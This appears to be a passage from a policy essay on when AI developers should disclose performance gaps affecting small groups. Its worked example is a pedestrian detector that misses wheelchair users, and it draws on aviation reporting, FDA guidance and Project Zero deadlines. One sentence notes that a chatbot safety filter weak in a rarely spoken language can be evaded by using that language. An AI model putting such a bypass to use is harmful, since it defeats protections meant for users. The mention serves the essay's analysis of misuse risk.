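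Companies have little choice about running drug trials, because they need them to get a drug approved. Those trials are therefore a poor guide to how a developer would treat an optional test on wheelchair users. The optional Plavix studies that the drug's makers turned down are a closer comparison, and the companies avoided that research even though no special law pushed them to avoid it.

### Confidential reports in aviation

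On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

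The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such near misses. The director of the programme that replaced it told General Aviation News (2012) that the FAA's programme didn't receive a single report. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them and take away their licences. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that many in aviation also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions.

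In April 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over as a neutral recipient of safety reports. It received 1,464 reports in the first quarter and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

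Eisenbraun writes that under the original protection, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved in an incident if someone reported it within five days. NASA staff removed names from the report, aiming to do so within 72 hours, and destroyed the original after 45 days. The protection didn't cover accidents or crimes, which NASA passed on with the reporter's name attached. In 1979 the head of the FAA tried to end what he called "blanket immunity", because the agency thought it couldn't enforce its rules properly while it was in place. Pilots' groups objected fiercely, and he settled for a smaller change.

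It's hard to say how much of the increase from zero to 1,464 was due to confidentiality or immunity alone, because pilots' organisations, which had mostly opposed the first system, backed the new one.

Denmark offers a cleaner comparison because confidentiality ended first there. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen (2007) in *Learning from Incidents*. In 2001 Parliament made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. It also made breaking confidentiality an offence, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

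Reports about flights then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. If the 75% is measured from the low point of 1998, reporting had only recovered to about nine-tenths of its 1996 level. The new legal duty to report could also explain some of the recovery. The earlier fall is more persuasive evidence because that duty can't explain it.

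In 1998 a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off in Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court. The court didn't punish them, but controllers' incident reports fell by 50%, Moxon reported. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how controllers in the United States filed far more reports under a later non-punitive programme than they had before.

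These are before-and-after comparisons without control groups, but they come from three countries and agree with one another. They show that people report less when reporting can hurt them, but not that companies test less, because a pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows about it whether or not there is a system for reporting it.

Aviation's confidentiality also went further than would be useful for AI. To win the industry's support, the FAA agreed to remove airline names and aircraft makes and models from the database. That did little harm when the hazard was a confusing instruction that any crew might hear. But a carmaker can't do much with a report that a detector misses wheelchair users if the report doesn't name the detector or the company that made it.

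### Getting companies to test anyway

Polinsky and Shavell write that if a government could specify exactly which tests every firm should run, it would be right to make firms disclose the results too, since none could avoid the duty by staying ignorant. But regulators don't know enough to write that list. American bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. A required test for pedestrian detectors could leave a similar gap, with every company testing one kind of manual wheelchair and none testing powered ones.

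Requiring tests is still the most direct answer for groups that regulators can name in advance. The rule would have to specify how many people to test as well as which group, because a company that wants to find nothing can test twenty people and report that the difference wasn't significant. For other groups, regulators could make companies state which ones they hadn't tested. That costs almost nothing and gives buyers a reason to value an untested product less.

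Protecting companies that report promptly is more complicated, because the protection has to reduce the specific cost that deters them. Waiving fines wouldn't change the outcome in the worked example, since the company is afraid of losing sales. Letting it report to a regulator in confidence while it prepared a repair might change the outcome, if that brought the loss below $15 million. The confidentiality would need a short time limit, because drivers and pedestrians would be exposed to the failure in the meantime.

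Protecting a company from injury claims because it disclosed a failure would be a mistake. If a report removed the company's liability, the company could file one and save the $20 million without closing the gap. The American aviation reporting system avoided the worst of this by excluding accidents and crimes from its protection.

The aviation evidence supports protecting engineers more than it supports protecting companies. Pilots and controllers fear for their jobs as individuals, and so does an employee whose manager doesn't want to hear that the product fails for wheelchair users. A neutral body could accept reports from engineers and name the product without revealing who sent them, although in a small team the manager might guess.

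Outside testing, by contrast, makes ignorance less useful to a company. If an independent laboratory might expose the gap too late for the company to save anything on liability, the company does better to test first when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 50%. IIHS and AAA showed that outsiders can find serious failures with a few cars and a dummy. But outsiders have to choose from thousands of possible groups, and for most rare groups the chance of exposure is surely well below 50%.

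Who chooses the test also matters. *Test Design*, a paper on how sellers decide what to measure, finds that when sellers choose, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a higher standard for passing could help. A certificate that a detector passed a pedestrian test would hide a subgroup gap just as an overall miss rate does. An outside laboratory should therefore choose the groups itself and publish a miss rate for each.

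The last proposal is to stop injured people from using a company's own safety tests against it in court. Its supporters argue that tests create evidence that opposing lawyers can use, so a cautious company won't run them. By contrast, the EU's new liability directive lets courts order companies to disclose such evidence.

A ban on using the results in court wouldn't restore testing in the worked example, where the deterrent is lost sales. It could also weaken the pressure to repair. Suppose a repair costs $25 million, and leaving the gap would cost the company $20 million in compensation for injuries, plus $10 million in punitive damages if a jury saw the test results. The company would then repair the gap only if the jury could see the results.

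Aviation again suggests a middle course. In cases of gross negligence, the FAA couldn't use a pilot's report to discipline anyone, but it could act on evidence it had obtained independently. Similarly, a court could exclude the company's test but allow the injured person to test the same detector. However, a wheelchair user hit by a car would then have to recruit a few hundred other wheelchair users for the test. It would be safer to exclude results only when the company had reported them promptly and fixed the gap.

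## Possible rules for when disclosure is required

A trigger rule specifies which findings a developer must disclose. The choice of rule matters most for rare groups, because a performance gap can multiply the risk to each member while barely changing the total risk across all groups.

Suppose that one company's cars meet pedestrians at 10 million crossings a year, and that 10,000 of those crossings involve wheelchair users. A dangerous miss, in which the car fails to brake for someone in its path, happens once per million crossings for everyone else and five times per million for wheelchair users. The expected numbers are

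everyone else: 9,990,000 × 1 / 1,000,000 = 9.99 a year

wheelchair users: 10,000 × 5 / 1,000,000 = 0.05 a year

Without the gap, wheelchair users would face 0.01 dangerous misses a year, so the gap adds 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. If ten wheelchair users each make 1,000 of the 10,000 crossings, each has a 1 in 200 chance of a dangerous miss every year, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a neighbour who crosses as often on foot.

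### Any confirmed gap, or any large ratio

The simplest rule would require developers to disclose every gap they have statistically confirmed. Its main advantage is that the company, which has an interest in the answer, doesn't decide whether a gap matters. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says manufacturers should give users all their performance data. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act also requires accuracy by group without setting a minimum gap, but only in a file for the authorities.

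But whether a developer can confirm a gap depends on the size of the test as well as the danger. In the invented fleet, road records would almost never confirm the fivefold gap, because a dangerous miss involving a wheelchair user happens only once in 20 years. The developer would have to find the gap in tests, and could avoid confirming it by testing too few people.

A ratio rule would require disclosure when a group's error rate is, say, at least twice everyone else's. US employment guidelines from 1978 used a similar test. If an employer selected one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the guidelines generally treated this as evidence of discrimination.

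The best evidence for a ratio rule comes from pulse oximeters. Martin and colleagues compared five fingertip models with blood tests from 903 intensive-care patients in England. On average, the devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. The FDA's draft guidance would accept a difference of 1.5 points. Yet when a patient's true oxygen level was 92% or lower, the devices were 2.3 to 7.1 times as likely to show a reassuring reading above 94% if the patient had darker skin. A small shift in readings moved many patients across the threshold for seeking help. A disclosure threshold should therefore apply to the errors that hurt people, in this case missed low oxygen, rather than to the device's raw readings.

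Ratios ignore how high the error rates are to begin with, and a required ratio can be impossible to reach when a system is bad for everyone. If a detector misses 60% of other people, no group can have twice that miss rate, because that would be 120%.

### Total harm, or risk to each person

Under a rule based on total expected harm, the developer would have to disclose a gap only if it added more than, say, 0.5 dangerous misses a year. A regulator with limited staff might reasonably prefer this rule, because it would hear first about the gaps that injure the most people. The gap for wheelchair users adds 0.04, so the developer would not have to disclose it. An update that made the system 0.4% worse for everyone else would add the same total harm, but most people would find that much less troubling than a fivefold risk for ten people.

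US securities law comes close to this rule, with the harm measured in money. Listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so injuries to other people count only if they might become expensive for the company. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how well this works for AI. They matched recorded incidents of harm caused by AI systems with the filings of the companies responsible, and sorted both into 24 types of risk.

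For half of the 1,901 incidents with filings before and after them, the company never disclosed that type of risk. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. A missed pedestrian is a system failure, but the study matched filings to incidents only by type of risk, and Allmendinger and colleagues report that almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A filing that only warned of errors in automated driving would therefore count as covering the gap for wheelchair users.

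Some favour "double materiality", under which companies also disclose risks to the people their activities affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. Disclosure would then no longer depend only on what matters to investors, but a company would still have to decide how large an effect on a small group must be to require disclosure.

A rule based on individual risk answers that directly. It asks how much extra danger each member of the group faces and weights it by severity:

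(risk to a group member − risk to everyone else) × severity > threshold

This rule doesn't consider the number of people in the group. The Ninth Circuit used much the same reasoning in *Davis* when it required a warning about a one-in-a-million risk of paralysis. To rate severity, a regulator could use the scale in the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), which runs from temporary discomfort to death. The guidance suggests plotting severity against how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, and tells manufacturers to reach a yes-or-no decision even in borderline cases.

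The weakness of an individual-risk rule is that groups have no natural minimum size. A developer can always divide people into smaller groups, such as wheelchair users in dark coats in the rain, until the results for some tiny group look terrible by chance. The rule therefore needs a standard of evidence or a list of groups chosen in advance.

### Only what the developer can't fix quickly

Another approach would excuse a developer that repairs the gap promptly. The public has little use for news of a problem that no longer exists, and the exemption gives the company a reason to hurry. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance works like this for medical devices. A manufacturer must normally report an unacceptable security risk to the agency, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce that duty if four conditions hold:

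- The manufacturer knows of no deaths or serious harm from the flaw.
- It tells its customers about the flaw within 30 days of learning of it.
- It distributes a tested fix within 60 days.
- It belongs to an industry group that shares information about such flaws, and passes on what it told customers.

This is less generous to companies than it sounds, since users still hear about the flaw and competitors may learn from it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, has a broader exclusion. According to TechTarget, manufacturers needn't report vulnerabilities they patch before anyone exploits them.

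Either rule would be difficult to copy because a repair is hard to prove. A programmer can often show that a security hole is closed, but a developer who retrains a detector until it finds all twenty wheelchair users in the test set has shown only that the detector's true miss rate for wheelchair users is probably below 15%. The exemption should require a second test on new people, though 60 days is a tight deadline for recruiting them. The rule also doesn't specify which unrepaired gaps are large enough to matter, so it must be combined with another rule.

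### Disclosure in stages

Under staged disclosure, the people who can act on a failure would hear about it first, and everyone else would hear after a deadline. Software security researchers have used this approach for years. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, gives the developer 90 days to release a fix. The team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, or at the deadline if there is no fix.

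The deadline seems to make developers fix flaws sooner. Project Zero's researchers had earlier spent more than a decade letting developers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and developers had fixed 95.5% of them in time. Google Project Zero acknowledges that certain companies moved its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so some of the improvement may have meant slower fixes for flaws that other researchers reported.

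Project Zero then found a problem similar to the fictional detector company's. Even after a chipmaker wrote a fix, phone users stayed exposed until the phone's manufacturer built it into an update. Since July 2025 the team has therefore announced, within about a week of each report, which company received it, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) calls this notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" because it gives no technical details. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page was still listing new reports under this trial in November 2026.

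Several recent proposals would bring staged disclosure to AI. *Position* (2025), a paper on learning from AI failures, recommends private notice, then a short period for repair, then publication. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted different audiences to receive different levels of detail, with the most sensitive material going only to trusted technical bodies. Colorado's repealed Act would have required notice to the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days, but not public disclosure.

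The channels for such reports are still poor. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and there was little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI covered either security vulnerabilities or incidents that had already happened. A detector that misses wheelchair users would fit awkwardly into any of those forms if there had been no attack or accident. Safety engineers call this kind of flaw a hazard. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 64% had a channel for reporting flaws, but only 18% had policies that explicitly recognised AI-specific vulnerabilities.

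Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting hazards as well as vulnerabilities and incidents. It asks whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could abuse it, then shows only the relevant questions. The reporter can send the result to several developers, databases and security bodies at once. This would help an outside researcher who finds a gap in a widely used model. It would also make it harder for a developer to claim ignorance, because receiving a report gives it actual knowledge of the flaw.

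However, a developer that finds its own gap has no outsider like Project Zero holding it to a deadline. The law would have to say when the disclosure period begins, most sensibly on the date of the internal test. It would also have to say who must be told first. Project Zero normally refuses to share details with third parties, partly because of leaks. Keeping a pedestrian detector's gap from the carmaker would be a mistake, since the detector company can't tell how dangerous the misses are without the carmaker's knowledge of the tracker and brakes.

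### Four findings under six rules

The rules give different results for the gap for children, the skin-tone gap that disappeared after revision, the reflective strips, and a version of the engineer's test in which the detector misses five of the twenty wheelchair users instead of four.

For the comparison, suppose that the rate of dangerous misses on the road is proportional to the measured miss rate, and that it is one per million crossings for everyone else. Suppose also that children and darker-skinned people each account for 1 million of the 10 million crossings, and wheelchair users and people in reflective strips for 10,000 each. The miss-rate figures for children and skin tone are averages over eight detectors.

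| Rule | Children | Skin tone | Reflective strips | 5 of 20 wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed gap | Yes | Yes in 2023, no after revision | Yes for the Mazda, doubtful for the Honda | Not before a second test |
| At least twice everyone else's rate | No (1.8) | No (about 1.25, then 1.0) | No (at most 1.7) | Yes (5) |
| Over 0.5 extra dangerous misses a year | Yes (0.8) | No (0.25, then none) | No (0.007) | No (0.04) |
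| Over 0.5 extra per million crossings for each member | Yes (0.8) | No (0.25, then none) | Yes (0.7) | Yes (4) |
| Only gaps without a prompt fix | Yes | No, if a recheck cleared it in time | Yes, unless an update works | No, if repaired and retested before launch |
| Staged disclosure | Carmaker and regulator now, public by the deadline | Private notice, then publication of the recheck | Carmaker and regulator now, public soon because the cars are in use | Carmaker now, public after a retest or at the deadline |

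Oddly, a ratio rule would not require disclosure of the best-documented of the four gaps, because the average ratio for children falls just under the threshold. If the rule were applied to each detector separately, it would require disclosure only for the four general-purpose detectors, which found more children than the specialized ones did.

The ratio rule also wouldn't require disclosure of the total failure with the reflective strips. The three cars in that study hit the dummy in 59% of all runs, so even a car that always hits it has only 1.7 times the overall rate. On an unlit road, the Honda didn't slow for plain black clothing either, so no rule about gaps would apply.

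The Mazda slowed for plain black clothing at every lighting level, so its failure with the strips is unlikely to be due to chance. The Honda responded so little without the strips that a few runs can't show whether they made it worse. IIHS also said the cause of the failures was unclear, so a repair within 60 days is unlikely.

The skin-tone result shows the limits of statistical confirmation. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap as large as the one first reported, but that gap disappeared on revision. A significance test can't rule out a problem in the models or the analysis. Testing new people with the same faulty setup wouldn't have revealed the problem either, so someone had to run the analysis again to find it.

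For children and darker-skinned people, the rules on total harm and individual risk give identical numbers, because each group accounts for exactly a million crossings. The rules differ only for the two small groups. The individual-risk rule would require disclosure for wheelchair users. That seems hasty when based on twenty people, though even the lowest plausible miss rate, about 9%, would add 0.8 dangerous misses per million crossings, which is still above the threshold. If the engineer had looked at 200 groups and picked out the worst, even that rate could be an overestimate, so the result justifies a private notice better than a public one.

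### Unequal risk that nobody chose

A person who takes a drug accepts some risk in exchange for a benefit, and a warning helps them decide. Pedestrians haven't agreed to any such exchange. The carmaker gets the sale and the driver gets a more convenient car, while wheelchair users bear most of the extra risk. Nobody could ask every pedestrian for consent. Publishing the failure is a weak substitute, but it lets wheelchair users object to a city council or a regulator, which can demand a repair or refuse a permit.

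Unequal risk is not wrong in itself. Children were in more danger than adults on roads long before cars were automated. But people at higher risk have a stronger complaint when a company could reduce the inequality cheaply. Much of the disagreement between the individual-risk and total-harm rules is about whether to compare people's complaints one at a time, as philosophers such as T. M. Scanlon do, or to add up harms. Suppose a repair costs $2 million, or $2 for each of a million car buyers. Compared one at a time, a buyer's complaint about $2 is trivial beside a wheelchair user's extra 1 in 250 risk each year. Someone who adds up harms would answer that the repair prevents 0.4 dangerous misses over ten years, at a cost of $5 million each, and that the same money might prevent more injuries elsewhere.

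Disclosing a gap usually costs much less than fixing it, so someone who thinks the fix is too expensive could still accept a duty to disclose.

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles, leans towards protecting each group. One principle would have the vehicles improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The government doesn't define "disproportionate". It also decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Even fewer crashes will involve wheelchair users, so a regulator applying the principle would need the developer's own subgroup tests.

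The strongest reply is that a system with a gap between groups may still make everyone safer. The consultation quotes Waymo's claim that its driverless cars have 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. Suppose a fleet achieves that for pedestrians in general but puts wheelchair users at five times the risk of other pedestrians. If human drivers endanger both groups equally, a wheelchair user's risk from the fleet is 5 × 8%, or 40%, of the risk from human drivers. Wheelchair users would be worse off with the fleet only if their risk were more than 12.5 times that of other pedestrians, so the UK principle would probably allow the fleet on the road.

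Overreacting could also be deadly. If the invented fleet has about 10 dangerous misses a year and is 92% safer than human drivers, humans would cause about 125 similar events over the same crossings. If a city suspended the fleet for a year because of the gap, it would prevent 0.04 dangerous events but add about 115.

That is a very good argument for deploying the fleet, but a poor one for keeping the gap secret. It depends on knowing the size of the gap, which could be a factor of 5 or 15, and only the company has measured it. If the company expects the public to panic, it can publish the gap together with a comparison to human drivers. Without that comparison, readers who learn that the fleet is five times as dangerous to one group as to other pedestrians could easily think it is five times as dangerous as human drivers.

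### Trade secrets, misuse and false alarms

Disclosing a miss rate gives away little that a developer might want to keep as a trade secret. Competitors would learn little from it about how the detector works, and they can buy the car and test it anyway. The training images and the model itself are more sensitive, but nobody at risk needs them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside reviews of AI developers, distinguishes four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A statement that somebody tested the detector would not help a wheelchair user. A summary with the number tested, the number missed, the confidence cut-off and the conditions would be enough, while the regulator and the carmaker could see more confidentially.

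Staging disclosure does not by itself resolve the dispute over secrecy, but only postpones it until the deadline. The law would also have to set the minimum content of the public summary in advance and stop confidentiality clauses in supply contracts from blocking notice to the regulator. Much of what companies call secrecy is also fear of bad publicity, which a delay reduces only if they use the time to fix the failure.

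The risk of misuse is a stronger objection to disclosure for some systems than for others. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing that a car fails to detect wheelchair users. But a burglar who knows that a security camera fails to detect people in a certain kind of coat can wear one. If a chatbot's safety filter works badly in a rarely spoken language, speakers of that language are less protected, and anyone who learns of the weakness can use the language to get around the filter.

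Staged disclosure works less well for subgroup gaps than for software flaws. Project Zero can announce that a phone has a flaw without saying how to exploit it, and even its full reports usually leave an attacker with a lot of work to do. An attacker can often exploit a subgroup gap knowing only the name of the group, but members of the group need the same information to protect themselves. The developers of the camera and the chatbot should have time to repair the gap before publication, but a long delay for the pedestrian detector would protect the company's reputation more than the public.

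Collecting reports also creates a risk. Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* points out that the resulting register of unrepaired weaknesses is an extraordinary target. Longpre and colleagues reduced that danger by designing their system not to keep the reports it sends. But a regulator has to keep them so that it can check later whether the company repaired the gap.

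Staging disclosure works best against false alarms. In the earlier example of 200 subgroups, a carmaker's engineers could handle the 17 or 18 provisional notices from the first round of tests, and the public would hear only about the six or seven findings confirmed in the second round, nearly all of them true. The second round would also miss about two real gaps, which would then go unreported, so the carmaker should keep the original counts.

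A company that dislikes its first result has little reason to pay for the second round of testing, but the deadline can give it a reason. If the company has to publish the raw count on day 90 whether or not it has retested, it can answer an alarming "5 of 20" only by testing more wheelchair users before then.
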